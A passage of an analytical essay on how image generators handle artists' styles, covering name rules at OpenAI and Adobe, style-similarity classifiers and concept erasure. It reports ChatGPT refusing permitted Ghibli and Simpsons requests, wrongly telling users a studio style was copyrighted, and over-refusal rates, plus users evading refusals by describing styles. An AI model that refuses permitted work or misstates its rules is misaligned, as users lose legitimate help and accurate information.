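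The third step is the strangest, because it removes the artist's name and then asks for the artist's look. Spyscape's *The Art Of Conversation* gives an example. The writer requested a cat in the style of Yayoi Kusama, a living Japanese artist known for polka dots and mirrored rooms. ChatGPT wrote a prompt for an oil painting of a cat in a room of "infinite mirrored reflections", covered in colourful polka dots and reminiscent of 1960s avant-garde art. It then described the results as inspired by Kusama's polka dot style. The prompt complied with the instructions, but it asked for Kusama's style about as clearly as it could without using her name.

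The same system treated public figures differently. When a prompt asked for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, ChatGPT changed him to "a political leader", and it changed LeBron James to "a professional basketball player". These replacements work because they fit many people. For artists, ChatGPT's instructions told it to preserve key aspects of the style. If it had treated artists like public figures, it would have turned the Kusama request into "a painting of a cat".

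The easier an artist's style is to describe, the more of it the rewrite probably preserves. A few words are enough to describe Kusama's. For the fox illustrator, ChatGPT might write "flat, delicate, whimsical", "contemporary picture books" and "gouache", which would fit hundreds of illustrators. The three adjectives might leave out the violet outlines. On the attribution reading, the rewrite therefore gives the least protection to artists whose styles are easiest to describe.

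ChatGPT didn't even remove names reliably. On October 24, 2023, it told Craner that it couldn't reference Matisse because he was "a relatively recent artist", and offered the three-adjective version instead (Craner, 2023). A week later it accepted a similar request, and the prompts it wrote still contained Matisse's name. It also agreed to work in the style of Jean-Michel Basquiat, ran into an error, and then refused when Craner asked again.

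None of these rules changed what the image model could draw. Bleeding Cool found that ChatGPT declined to draw a caped crusader in the style of the comics artist Jim Lee, but Bing's free version of DALL-E 3 accepted the request.

### Studio Ghibli

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced a "conservative approach" to artists' styles and again a refusal of requests for the style of a living artist. Dead artists whom the 100-year rule would have excluded were apparently now allowed. An Axios reporter experimented with the styles of two of them, Keith Haring, who died in 1990, and LeRoy Neiman, who died in 2012. OpenAI also now allowed "broader studio styles", whereas the 2023 instructions had told ChatGPT to replace studios' names.

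Within days, users had turned family photographs and internet memes into images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. But ChatGPT sometimes refused such requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports both results from testing and suggests that the copyright warnings may have come from the language model's own behavior rather than a deliberate restriction.

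Some of what ChatGPT told users about its limits contradicted OpenAI's policy. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral* that when Futurism asked about Ghibli, ChatGPT replied that the studio's style was copyrighted and that it couldn't explicitly mimic it. OpenAI repeated that studio styles were allowed, and Altman wrote that the system was refusing some pictures it should have made. ChatGPT also turned many of the Axios reporter's photographs into scenes from *The Simpsons* but refused one, saying the series was "a copyrighted and trademarked property".

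Landymore also identified the basic problem with the distinction between artists and studios. Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive and 84, pioneered what people think of as the Ghibli look and directed most of the studio's best-known films. The Star's *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns* (2025) described the pictures as in Miyazaki's distinct style. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should have refused a user who asked for "Miyazaki" and made a picture for one who asked for "Studio Ghibli", though both probably wanted the same thing.

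Treating studios separately has some merit, because hundreds of people work on an animated film, including background painters and colour designers, and it would be unfair to credit one man with everything they do. But in a prompt, "Ghibli" mostly means the look of Miyazaki's films, which not all of the studio's films share. Isao Takahata made *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* (2013) at Ghibli in loose, sketchy lines and pale watercolour, and probably few people who asked for a Ghibli portrait expected that.

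Very small studios are also a problem for a rule about names. Suppose the fox illustrator works alone but publishes her books as Violet Fox Studio. The rule would forbid using her style under her own name but allow it under the studio's. OpenAI could list a studio's name as an alias for the artist who leads it, but then it would have to judge, for every studio, whether one living person is mainly responsible for the look, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

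Users also learned to describe a style instead of naming the artist, as ChatGPT had done in 2023. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, someone complained that ChatGPT wouldn't make a street scene in the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer. Another member blamed the living-artist rule and suggested asking for layered composition, deep shadows and golden-orange light instead. The first user thanked them and remarked on having to be more specific when imitating styles from now on.

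Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm, but the refusal to imitate living artists' styles remained a blanket one.

OpenAI's own tests suggest why it might want fewer refusals, though they covered all its image policies together and so don't show the effect on styles alone. On prompts from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, cut the rate of forbidden output from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised the share of permitted requests refused from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. Both changes were much smaller on prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, where forbidden output fell from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent.

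### Name rules in 2026

Adobe Stock, Adobe's stock image marketplace, has one of the strictest rules now in force. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from putting an artist's name in a picture's title or keywords, or in the prompt for an AI-generated image. The ban also covers the names of creative works and phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". It makes no exception for dead artists. Photographs, illustrations and vector drawings may refer to an artist in a relevant editorial context, but AI-generated images may not. Adobe had the same rule on its site in September.

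Buyers on a marketplace search by title and keyword. If a contributor could tag an AI fox with the illustrator's name, people looking for her work would find the imitation, as happened to people who searched for Kelly McKernan. Adobe's rule addresses this directly, so it helps considerably if the norm is read as a ban on passing off. The part about prompts is harder to enforce, because a contributor may have typed the prompt into another company's program and can leave it out of the submission. Even under a rule about names, the fox itself can look exactly like the illustrator's work.

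Microsoft promised to let living artists report their names so that it could limit images associated with them, according to the Bing Image Creator FAQ quoted in PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*. This way Microsoft doesn't have to guess who objects, but the offer protects only artists who have heard of it.

OpenAI's rule on artists' styles in images has become harder to find. Neither the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, contains one. The later card breaks down its safety results by categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and political images, but not by style. OpenAI may well still refuse requests to imitate an artist's style, but an illustrator couldn't tell from these documents.

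The rule has grown stricter for prose. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes a comparison of five chatbots, based on 35 responses, that the research outlet No Latency published on July 15, 2026. ChatGPT and Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, Claude and Copilot complied with caveats, and Gemini complied without any. ChatGPT still imitated dead authors then, but by July 27 it was declining those requests too.

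The Next Web suggests that OpenAI had changed its rule to cover authors whose work is still in copyright, rather than living authors, because ChatGPT cited copyright when it refused to imitate Agatha Christie. But the same article reports that ChatGPT also declined to imitate Charles Dickens, who died in 1870. Either the rule is different or ChatGPT applies it inconsistently, as it did with Matisse.

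The way to get around the rule has hardly changed since 2023. When someone asked for John Steinbeck's style, ChatGPT declined, then produced a 750-word Depression-era story based on broader qualities such as "stark naturalism" and "economic hardship". Hajdari (2026) notes in *Copyright win* that users may still get what they want by describing an author's style without naming the author.

### Rules and standards

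Lawyers would call a ban on names a rule, and "do not imitate this artist's style" a standard. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ mainly in when someone decides what is forbidden. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive in the circumstances. Rules take more work to write, but they tend to be the better choice for things that happen often, because a standard's content has to be worked out again for each case.

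Image requests happen very often. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 on compiling a list of names and almost nothing on each check, while a human editor charges $2 to judge a request. The list becomes cheaper after about 50,000 requests, which a popular service would receive very quickly. (A model that judges requests against a written policy might cost far less than $2 a time, and this would weaken the argument for a rule.)

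The usual complaint about rules is that they are both over- and under-inclusive. Whoever writes a rule has to choose a proxy in advance, and nobody can adjust it when it doesn't fit a case. A name rule stops the illustrator from getting a background for her own book, and lets the publisher get his twelve foxes if he describes them without naming her.

Kaplow thought this complaint often rests on an unfair comparison between a simple rule and a complicated standard. A rule can have any number of exceptions. For example, a developer could add one for artists who have proved their identity, which would allow the illustrator's own request.

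Under-blocking is much harder to fix this way. To cover the publisher, the developer would have to write down which combinations of outlines, paint and animals are too close to the illustrator's work. If Sibley's view of words like "delicate" also holds for styles, no such description will be enough. A looser description, such as "animals in gouache", would cover the publisher but also much of children's publishing.

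The same problem affects training if the developer uses the rule to label examples. A program can label a million prompts by looking for names, and a second program with the same list will agree with it every time, but this shows only that the labels are consistent. Suppose that in one month a model makes 1,000 pictures that most viewers would attribute to the illustrator, 600 of them from prompts that name her. A model that has learned the labels perfectly will refuse those 600 requests and grant the other 400, and its measured accuracy will be 100 per cent. Some users who were refused will then rephrase their requests, so more than 400 pictures will probably get through.

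### Why have a name rule anyway?

A developer might accept these faults because a name rule stops the most explicit requests. Somebody who types the illustrator's name plainly wants her style, so the developer doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. Many people who love her foxes probably couldn't say what makes them hers, so if they can't use her name, some will get a more ordinary fox and be content with it.

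Artists can also check and challenge a name rule. The illustrator can ask whether she is on the list and demand that the developer add her. She would find it much harder to dispute a style score of 0.81. Unlike a threshold based on the similarity between real artists, the rule protects every artist on the list equally, though a newcomer may have to wait for an update.

Predictability is another advantage of a written rule about names, although OpenAI made little use of it. Users can plan around a rule if the developer publishes it and a program applies it mechanically. In 2023 ChatGPT had instructions not to mention the policy, and it applied the policy to Matisse in two different ways within a week. Much of the inconsistency that testers found arose because a language model was carrying out the rule. A plain search for names can give unreasonable answers, but it gives the same answer every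 time.

### The six requests

The table below shows how three of the actual rules apply to the six test requests. The 2025 column assumes that only names trigger OpenAI's refusal.

| Request | ChatGPT's reported instructions, 2023 | OpenAI's living-artist refusal, 2025 | Adobe Stock, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Illustrator named | Replace her name with a description | Refuses | Rejects |
| B. Traits only | Allow | Allows | Allows |
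| C. Studio or movement | Replace the studio's name, allow the movement | Allows both | Probably rejects the studio, allows the movement |
| D. Uploaded pictures | Not possible at the time | Allows | Allows |
| E. Accidental likeness | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| F. Parody, teaching, the artist | Replace her name if the prompt contains it | Refuses if the prompt names her | Rejects if the prompt names her |

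In 2023, ChatGPT turned request A into something close to request B by replacing the illustrator's name with a list of her traits. The 2025 refusal at least left the user to think of the traits. Request C is the only one on which all three rules differ. They differ over the studio, where it is hardest to infer from a name whose style the user wants.

F shows over-blocking most clearly. A teacher who wants to show a class how the illustrator uses outlines will probably name her, and so will a parodist. The illustrator can get her background by leaving her own name out of the prompt, but then the rule treats her the same as a rival who does this.

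A developer could reduce the mistakes on F by adding exceptions, and could settle C by deciding which studios belong on the list. But D and E would get through no matter how long the list became, because the user hasn't typed a name in either case.

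## Can a classifier measure an artist's style?

To catch uploaded pictures (request D) and accidental likenesses (request E), a developer needs a program that computes how close the finished fox is to the illustrator's work. Researchers already use such programs to compare image models. But a program can give every picture a score without measuring any one artist's style.

### Building a style score

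In its simplest form, a style score is the average cosine similarity between the new fox and the illustrator's reference works:

s(x, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(x, aᵢ)

Here x is the embedding of the fox and A contains the embeddings a₁ to aₙ of the reference works. Some programs instead compare the fox with the average of the reference embeddings. A filter blocks the fox if its score is above a threshold.

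Most of the difficulty is in the encoder, the network that turns each picture into an embedding. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues introduced a widely used encoder, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). They took 12 million captioned web images, tagged them with the artists, movements and materials named in the captions, and removed duplicates. This left 511,921 images with 3,840 distinct tags. The encoder was trained to give similar embeddings to images that shared a tag and dissimilar embeddings to images that shared none.

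The encoder also learned to match altered copies of the same image. Engineers training a network to recognise objects usually blur or recolour the copies so that it learns to ignore such changes. Somepalli and colleagues only flipped, rotated and resized them, because colour and texture are part of style.

CSD therefore learned what counts as a style largely from captions on the web. Somepalli and colleagues define style strictly by attribution to an artist. They write that this definition is "certainly not a golden truth" and that they chose it because they could build a dataset with it. It works fairly well as a proxy. In a test on paintings by 1,119 artists, the closest match to a painting was by the same artist 64.56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.09 per cent for a random guess. CSD often confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes.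 It also often confused Picasso and Braque, whose paintings pigeons had also treated alike.

In a small survey, 30 people without special training tried to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth, and they did worse than most of the encoders. But the attribution reading of the style norm depends on what viewers would attribute to the illustrator, so a program like CSD can identify painters more accurately than viewers do and still be wrong about whether a picture meets the norm.

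Somepalli and colleagues also proposed cut-offs. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly released image model, make paintings in the style of 96 artists, and compared each picture with the average of the artist's embeddings. After inspecting the results, they supposed that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. Greg Rutkowski's score was low, and they later learned that the model's training data reportedly contained none of his work. This is encouraging for auditing a model over many pictures, but a filter has to classify each picture separately.

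### Recovering the name, or listing the traits

Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, had tried a simpler test. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "Artwork from" and the name of each of 70 living artists. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to assign each picture one of 73 labels: the 70 names and three generic labels such as "Digital Artwork". CLIP matched 81.0 per cent of the pictures to the right name. When the researchers replaced the artists with randomly generated names, the figure was 8.6 per cent.

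This evidence of imitation may be weaker than it looks, because many image generators use CLIP themselves, for example to interpret prompts. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) warns that when CLIP recognises the style a prompt asked for, the agreement may come from a bias it shares with the generator. Suppose both networks associate an artist's name with neon colours that she has never used. CLIP will then pick her name for a neon picture that looks nothing like her work. Casper and colleagues also compared the generated pictures with one real picture by each artist, and found a significant match for 63 of the 70 artists. This is further evidence of imitation, though they used CLIP to measure these matches too.

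ArtSavant, the tool presented in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, works with sets of pictures because a single picture may not be typical of its artist. Its neural classifier identified the right painter, out of 372, for 72.8 per cent of individual paintings. When its predictions for all of an artist's test paintings were combined by vote, it identified 89.3 per cent of the artists. The accuracy of a filter that checks each fox separately would probably be closer to the lower figure. The publisher who generates twelve foxes gives the developer better evidence than the father who generates one, but only if the developer considers all twelve together.

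The second part of ArtSavant tries to describe a style in words. CLIP tags each painting from a list of 260 tags, such as "simple colors" and "broad brushwork", and a program searches for combinations that only one artist uses. This identified 61.6 per cent of the artists. An illustrator could read such a combination and dispute it. But one combination that singled out Loiseau was "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic". Many of Monet's paintings would also fit that description, so it is probably unique to Loiseau only because of how CLIP happened to tag the other artists' work. People also disagreed about the tags. When three people judged whether a tag fitted a picture, all three agreed in only 51 per cent of cases.

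On generated pictures, ArtSavant's neural classifier recognised an average of 20.2 per cent of the intended artists, far below Casper and colleagues' 81.0 per cent. The two studies used different artists and prompts, and ArtSavant counted an artist as recognised only if at least half of the pictures in a set matched. Still, both studies tested versions of Stable Diffusion, and someone who read only one of them would think the answer was more settled than it is.

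### Closer to Goya than to Doré

A high score is evidence of the illustrator's style only if her own works get higher scores than other people's do. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For each artist, Frochte computed three numbers:

- w, the median cosine similarity between two different works by the artist
- c, the highest median similarity between the artist's works and those of any one other artist
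- g = w − c, the discrimination gap

For the French artist Gustave Doré, w is 0.263. Francisco Goya's works come closest to his, with a median similarity of 0.330. The gap is 0.263 − 0.330 = −0.067 (−0.066 in Frochte's table, which rounds after subtracting). By this measure, a Doré typically resembles a Goya more than it resembles another Doré.

These numbers also mean that no single cut-off suits both Doré and Goya. If a program averages the similarities, a genuine Doré typically scores about 0.26 against his other works, so a cut-off of 0.5 would count his style as absent. Averaging the embeddings first and scaling the result to length one raises the score to roughly 0.5. Goya's works are much more alike, with a median similarity of 0.745, so a genuine Goya would score about 0.75 by the first method and 0.86 by the second.

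The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists and between 0 and 0.05 for another 18. Frochte also checked how often two random works by the same artist scored as more similar than a random pair of one work by that artist and one by their closest competitor. This happened 46.9 per cent of the time for the 20 artists with negative gaps, which is close to chance. For the other 69 artists it happened 69.2 per cent of the time, so about three in ten comparisons were still wrong.

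Only 3 of the 20 flagged artists had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely below zero, and even these don't hold up after a correction for searching through 89 artists. When other statistics replaced the median, the number of flagged artists ranged from 13 to 31, and between a third and nearly half of the names on the list changed. Frochte therefore treats the rate as the result and pairs such as Doré and Goya as illustrations. A negative gap also isn't necessarily an encoder error, because two painters of the same school may really look alike.

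The share of artists with a negative gap depends on the collection. Adding an artist can turn another artist's positive gap negative but never the reverse, because c is a maximum over all other artists. In a collection from WikiArt, the share rose from 4.7 per cent among 32 artists to 14.8 per cent among 128. In ArtBench-10, which has 1,639 artists, it was 39.4 per cent. Having few works per artist also raises the share. With 89 artists and ten works each, it was between 19 and 28 per cent in all three collections.

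A developer who wants to protect living illustrators will face both problems. The list of artists will be long, and the newer ones will have published little. Many will also work in similar ways. When Frochte sampled 128 artists from a single broad style, 25.9 per cent had a negative gap, compared with 13.6 per cent when the artists came from ten styles.

### What can be repaired

Frochte found three causes, of which two have a remedy. One is density: some artists' works lie so close together that they score highly against almost everything. Goya was the closest competitor of seven artists, when about one would be expected. The remedy is a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of pictures that have close neighbours everywhere:

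CSLS(x, A) = 2s(x, A) − r(x) − (1/n) Σ r(aᵢ)

Here r is a picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection. When Frochte scored pictures against all of an artist's works, as a filter would, 12 artists had a negative gap before the correction and 4 after it. (The count before the correction was 12 rather than 20 because averaging removes some noise.) However, a corrected score depends on the collection, so a developer who adds new artists can't assume the old threshold still works.

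Technique is another cause. Doré painted, drew and made prints, and CSD places an artist's oil paintings at some distance from the same artist's prints. Two works by one artist averaged a similarity of 0.496 if they used the same technique and 0.366 if they didn't. When Frochte kept only the paintings of 67 artists, the number of artists with a negative gap fell from 15 to 9. A developer should therefore keep separate reference sets for the illustrator's gouaches and her black-and-white book.

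It might seem sensible to match subjects as well, but this backfired. When Frochte kept only the portraits of 99 WikiArt artists, the number with a negative gap rose from 10 to 17. Frochte's explanation is that the subject is part of what distinguishes one painter from another, which fits Goodman's view that subject belongs to style. The foxes, owls and tram stops should all stay in the reference set. (Frochte calls the advice on technique and subject a well-supported hypothesis, because it rests on two experiments.)

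The third cause is a shared tradition, and none of the corrections Frochte tried removed it. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin both painted Russian forests and open landscapes in the nineteenth century. Levitan used softer colour and looser brushwork, while Shishkin painted with botanical precision, but Levitan's works scored as more similar to Shishkin's (0.319) than to one another (0.289). Frochte suggests that CSD's training may have contributed to this, because it treated two images as alike if they shared any tag, including one for a movement or for oil paint. That can't be the whole explanation, since three encoders trained without style tags had the same problem.

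### Generated pictures

A filter has to score generated pictures, so Frochte also had four image models (Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2) imitate eight of the artists. Each prompt named the artist and described the subject and technique of a real work. Frochte then compared each generated picture with the works of all 89 artists to see whose were closest.

| | Four artists with a positive gap | Four artists with a negative gap |
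|---|---|---|
| Genuine works closest to the right artist | 23 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Generated pictures closest to the intended artist | 88 of 95 | 1 of 92 |

The genuine works in the second group fail as badly as the imitations, so the bottom row doesn't show whether the models can imitate that group. The CSLS correction barely helped, with 3 of 92. Of the 24 pictures in Levitan's style, 19 came closest to Shishkin, the competitor predicted from the gap. A filter with a threshold low enough to catch imitations of Levitan will probably also block many pictures in Shishkin's style.

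A positive gap doesn't guarantee that the score works either. Goya had one of the largest gaps, and every picture generated in his style came closest to his works. Frochte repeated the test without Goya's name, describing only the subject and the technique, and all 18 pictures still came closest to Goya. The score was detecting etchings, since Goya's reference works were all etchings and few other artists in the collection were mainly printmakers.

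The same could easily happen to the fox illustrator. If a developer compares her gouaches only with Old Masters, her gap will look large, but the filter may block any flat gouache of an animal. The comparison set has to include other picture-book illustrators, even though this will make her gap smaller.

Frochte's test was small, with eight artists and at most one picture per work and model, and it treated authorship as the right answer. *World Editing* (2026) compared CSD with human judgement directly. Nine people with gaming experience judged whether 40 textures made by AI agents matched a video game's art style. A texture that the majority accepted had a 0.54 chance of scoring higher on CSD than one it rejected, and a 0.66 chance on a rival measure. Guessing would give 0.5. Game textures are very different from picture books, but the result is a reason to test any encoder against editors'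 votes before trusting it.

### Tests that are too easy

Reported accuracy is often much higher than this, but it depends on what the test required. Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks*, report 99.4 per cent. Their program received a painting, a version of that painting altered by an image model, and an unrelated picture. It succeeded if it rated the altered version as more similar to the original than the unrelated picture was. This is closer to detecting copies than to recognising a style, because the program never had to tell one artist from a similar one.

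A test of whether a classifier can identify a movement is also too easy if the classifier can recognise the painter instead. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, used 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. The classifier assigned each painting the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the neighbours could include other works by the same painter, and 77 per cent when Ashton excluded those works.

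| Movement | Same painter allowed | Same painter excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 94% | 90% |
| Cubism | 85% | 80% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 98% | 85% |
| Surrealism | 71% | 51% |

Impressionist paintings look enough alike that the classifier could recognize work by an Impressionist it hadn't been trained on. For Surrealism, it relied much more on having been trained on the same painter's work. Surrealism was the hardest movement for all four encoders that Ashton tried, including one trained on images without any text. Ashton suggests that the Surrealists share an idea more than a look. The collection was small. The movements also differed in subject, so the classifier may have partly been separating subjects, such as landscapes and still lifes, rather than styles.

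When a norm is about one artist, the aim is to recognise the painter, but Ashton's results imply that this is hardest in the movements with the clearest shared style. The classifier named the painter correctly for only 24 per cent of the Cubist works.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar artists

*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on a much larger scale, with 1.95 million generated pictures and 110 artists. The classifiers predicted, from the picture alone, which artist the prompt had named. Some prompts were simple ("A picture of [subject] in the style of [artist]"). Others were long prompts written by users of the image service Midjourney, in which the researchers had substituted a different artist's name.

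The table gives accuracy on pictures from one model, SDXL. The trained network learned from generated pictures in the styles of the 100 familiar artists. CSD matched each picture to the closest one in a set of generated pictures with known prompts.

| | 100 familiar artists, simple prompt | 100 familiar artists, long prompt | 10 new artists, simple prompt | 10 new artists, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
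| Random guess | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CSD | 66.4% | 30.1% | 84.6% | 44.4% |
| Trained network | 74.9% | 40.3% | 75.5% | 57.7% |

Long prompts make both methods much less accurate. New artists look easier only because there were ten names to choose from instead of a hundred. On the Midjourney pictures, which give a better idea of the difficulty, the trained network was right 56.8 per cent of the time with 34 familiar artists and 16.8 per cent with 96 new ones. CSD, the general-purpose encoder, was right 34.4 and 42.8 per cent of the time. An illustrator who isn't famous is more likely to be new to a classifier, so CSD may be the better choice for her.

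Training on pictures from one image model also did little to improve accuracy on pictures from another. A developer can manage this by generating as many training pictures as it likes from its own model, but it may have to retrain the classifier with every release.

Some of the misses weren't really mistakes about style. A long prompt that asks for a "hyper realistic" 3D cat may leave little of the named artist's look in the picture. Such a picture should pass on the attribution reading, even if the prompt named the artist. But a classifier still scores on the benchmark by recovering the name, so the benchmark measures how well someone could enforce the name reading without seeing the prompt. This would suit Adobe Stock, which can't check its contributors' prompts. Detecting whether the prompt had named any artist was an easier task, but it was also far from solved. The best methods got 92.5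 per cent on simple prompts and 70.7 per cent on long ones, where guessing would get 50.

### Innocent pictures per imitation caught

Accuracy figures like these usually come from tests in which every artist appears equally often. In real use, almost none of the pictures imitate any given illustrator. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a service makes 1,000,000 pictures a day, of which 1,000 imitate the fox illustrator. The developer considers three thresholds for her style score.

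| Threshold | Imitations caught | False-alarm rate | Innocent pictures blocked | Innocent pictures blocked per imitation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 5% | 49,950 | 53 |
| Middle | 800 | 1% | 9,990 | 12 |
| High | 500 | 0.1% | 999 | 2 |

In general, if p is the share of pictures that are imitations, t the share of imitations that the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, the last column is

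f(1 − p) / (t p)

If only 100 of the million pictures were imitations, the middle threshold would wrongly block about 125 pictures for each imitation it caught, even though the classifier itself would be unchanged.

A false-alarm rate that seems negligible for one artist can make a service unusable when it protects a thousand. Suppose the service protects 1,000 illustrators, each with the high threshold and its false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the false alarms were independent, an innocent picture would set off at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a picture of a fox that triggers one illustrator's alarm will often trigger her colleagues' alarms too.

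A filter that tries to detect any named artist would be more likely to flag correctly, because many prompts name one. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that 14.7 per cent named one artist and another 10.8 per cent named several. Many of those artists died long ago, though, and few people object to imitating them.

### Who should choose the threshold?

The score ranks pictures by how closely they resemble the illustrator's work. By choosing a threshold, the developer decides how many innocent users to turn away to stop one more imitation. In the invented example, moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 300 more imitations and blocks 8,991 more innocent pictures, or about 30 for each extra imitation caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks about 266 more for each extra imitation caught. The first move makes sense only to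 someone who thinks a missed imitation does at least 30 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked picture, and data about style can't show whether that is true.

The developer usually makes this choice, but it isn't neutral. It loses customers when it blocks innocent pictures and loses nothing directly when the illustrator misses a commission, so it will tend to prefer a high threshold. The illustrator would have the opposite bias, since she loses nothing when a father can't get his birthday card. It would be fairer for both sides to argue about the ratio in the last column, which anyone can understand, and for the engineers to find the threshold that produces it. They would need a separate threshold for each artist, because Doré and Goya score so differently against their own works.

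The developer should at least publish the error rates. Pictures just above the threshold could also go to a human editor, who would judge the drawing of the fox rather than its score. But at the middle threshold in the example, checking even one picture in ten would mean reviewing over a thousand pictures a day for a single illustrator.

### The six requests again

Suppose the developer has good reference works for the illustrator and her colleagues, and checks every picture before the user sees it.

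| Request | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A. Illustrator named | Blocks a close likeness, allows a poor one | The likeness may score higher for a colleague |
| B. Traits only | Same as A | Same as A |
| C. Studio or movement | Blocks a studio's look if the developer has listed it, allows a movement | A picture in the movement's style may trigger the alarm for one of its painters |
| D. Uploaded pictures | Blocks a close likeness | Same as A |
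| E. Accidental likeness | Blocks a close likeness | The user has no idea what to change |
| F. Parody, teaching, the artist | Blocks a close likeness | Blocks most of the legitimate uses |

Requests A and B now get the same answer if they produce the same fox, which no rule about names could achieve. Rephrasing the prompt helps the user only if the new picture looks less like the illustrator's work, which is the filter's purpose. The filter also handles request D better, because the developer can score the eight uploaded pictures along with the result, and a set of pictures identifies an artist more reliably than a single picture does.

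For E, refusing is a poor response, since the user asked for nothing objectionable. The service could discard the fox and generate another from different noise, and the user might never notice. This wouldn't work if the model draws nearly every picture-book fox in the illustrator's manner. The developer would then have to change the model itself, for example by training it to produce lower scores, but it might learn to fool the encoder.

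F fares worse under a classifier than under a name rule. A good parody has to resemble its target, and the classifier blocks the picture however the user asks for it, so leaving out the name no longer helps. The better a background suits the illustrator's next book, the more likely the classifier is to block it, unless the developer can tell some other way that she is the one asking.

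## How is a model trained not to produce a style?

A filter can reject an image only after the model has generated it, and users can delete the filter once a developer has released the model's weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) notes that Stable Diffusion first came with a filter for sexual images that was easy to disable.

The developer could remove the illustrator's pictures from the training data and retrain the model, but this is expensive and may not work. Retraining Stable Diffusion without explicit images took 150,000 GPU hours. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from an earlier version. Leaving out one illustrator might achieve even less, because the model would still learn from everyone else who uses gouache and violet outlines.

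Adjusting a finished model takes less computation than training a new one. A developer can penalise pictures that get a high style score, or change how the model responds to an artist's name. The second approach is called concept erasure.

### Pictures that a classifier cannot place

The idea of penalising recognisable styles predates today's image generators. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a Creative Adversarial Network. It builds on an earlier design in which one network, the generator, makes pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Elgammal and colleagues argued that a generator trained this way can only imitate, because it does best when its pictures look like existing art. They therefore also trained the discriminator to sort real paintings into styles such as Baroque and Impressionism, and penalised the generator whenever its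 pictures were easy to sort.

The generator's loss was

L = log(1 − D(x)) − Σₖ [(1/K) log p(k|x) + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p(k|x))]

Here x is the generated picture, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real art, K is the number of styles, and p(k|x) is the estimated probability that x belongs to style k. The first term falls as the picture looks more like art. The rest is smallest when every style gets the same probability, 1/K. With two styles, it comes to 1.39 if the classifier splits the probability 50 to 50, 2.41 at 90 to 10, and 4.62 at 99 to 1. It grows without limit as the probability of one style approaches 1.

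The two parts oppose each other by design. Elgammal and colleagues drew on the psychologist Colin Martindale, who thought that artists keep changing their work because audiences get used to it, but make only small changes at a time because audiences dislike too much novelty.

Viewers couldn't distinguish the pictures from works by contemporary artists shown at top art fairs. This doesn't show whether they also found the styles hard to classify, which is what the loss rewarded.

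The loss would also need changing before it could enforce the style norm. It discourages Impressionism, which nobody wants to forbid, and it does nothing for the fox illustrator, because she isn't one of the K categories. A picture could be equally far from Baroque and Cubism and still look exactly like hers. A developer who wanted to protect her could instead fine-tune a model with a loss such as

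L = L₀ + λ max(0, s(x, A) − τ)

where L₀ is the ordinary training loss, s(x, A) is the style score of picture x against her works, τ is the highest score the developer will accept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Why the score stops measuring style

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A style score may work tolerably on pictures that nobody made to get a low score, but training against the score selects for pictures that get one, which can make it less reliable.

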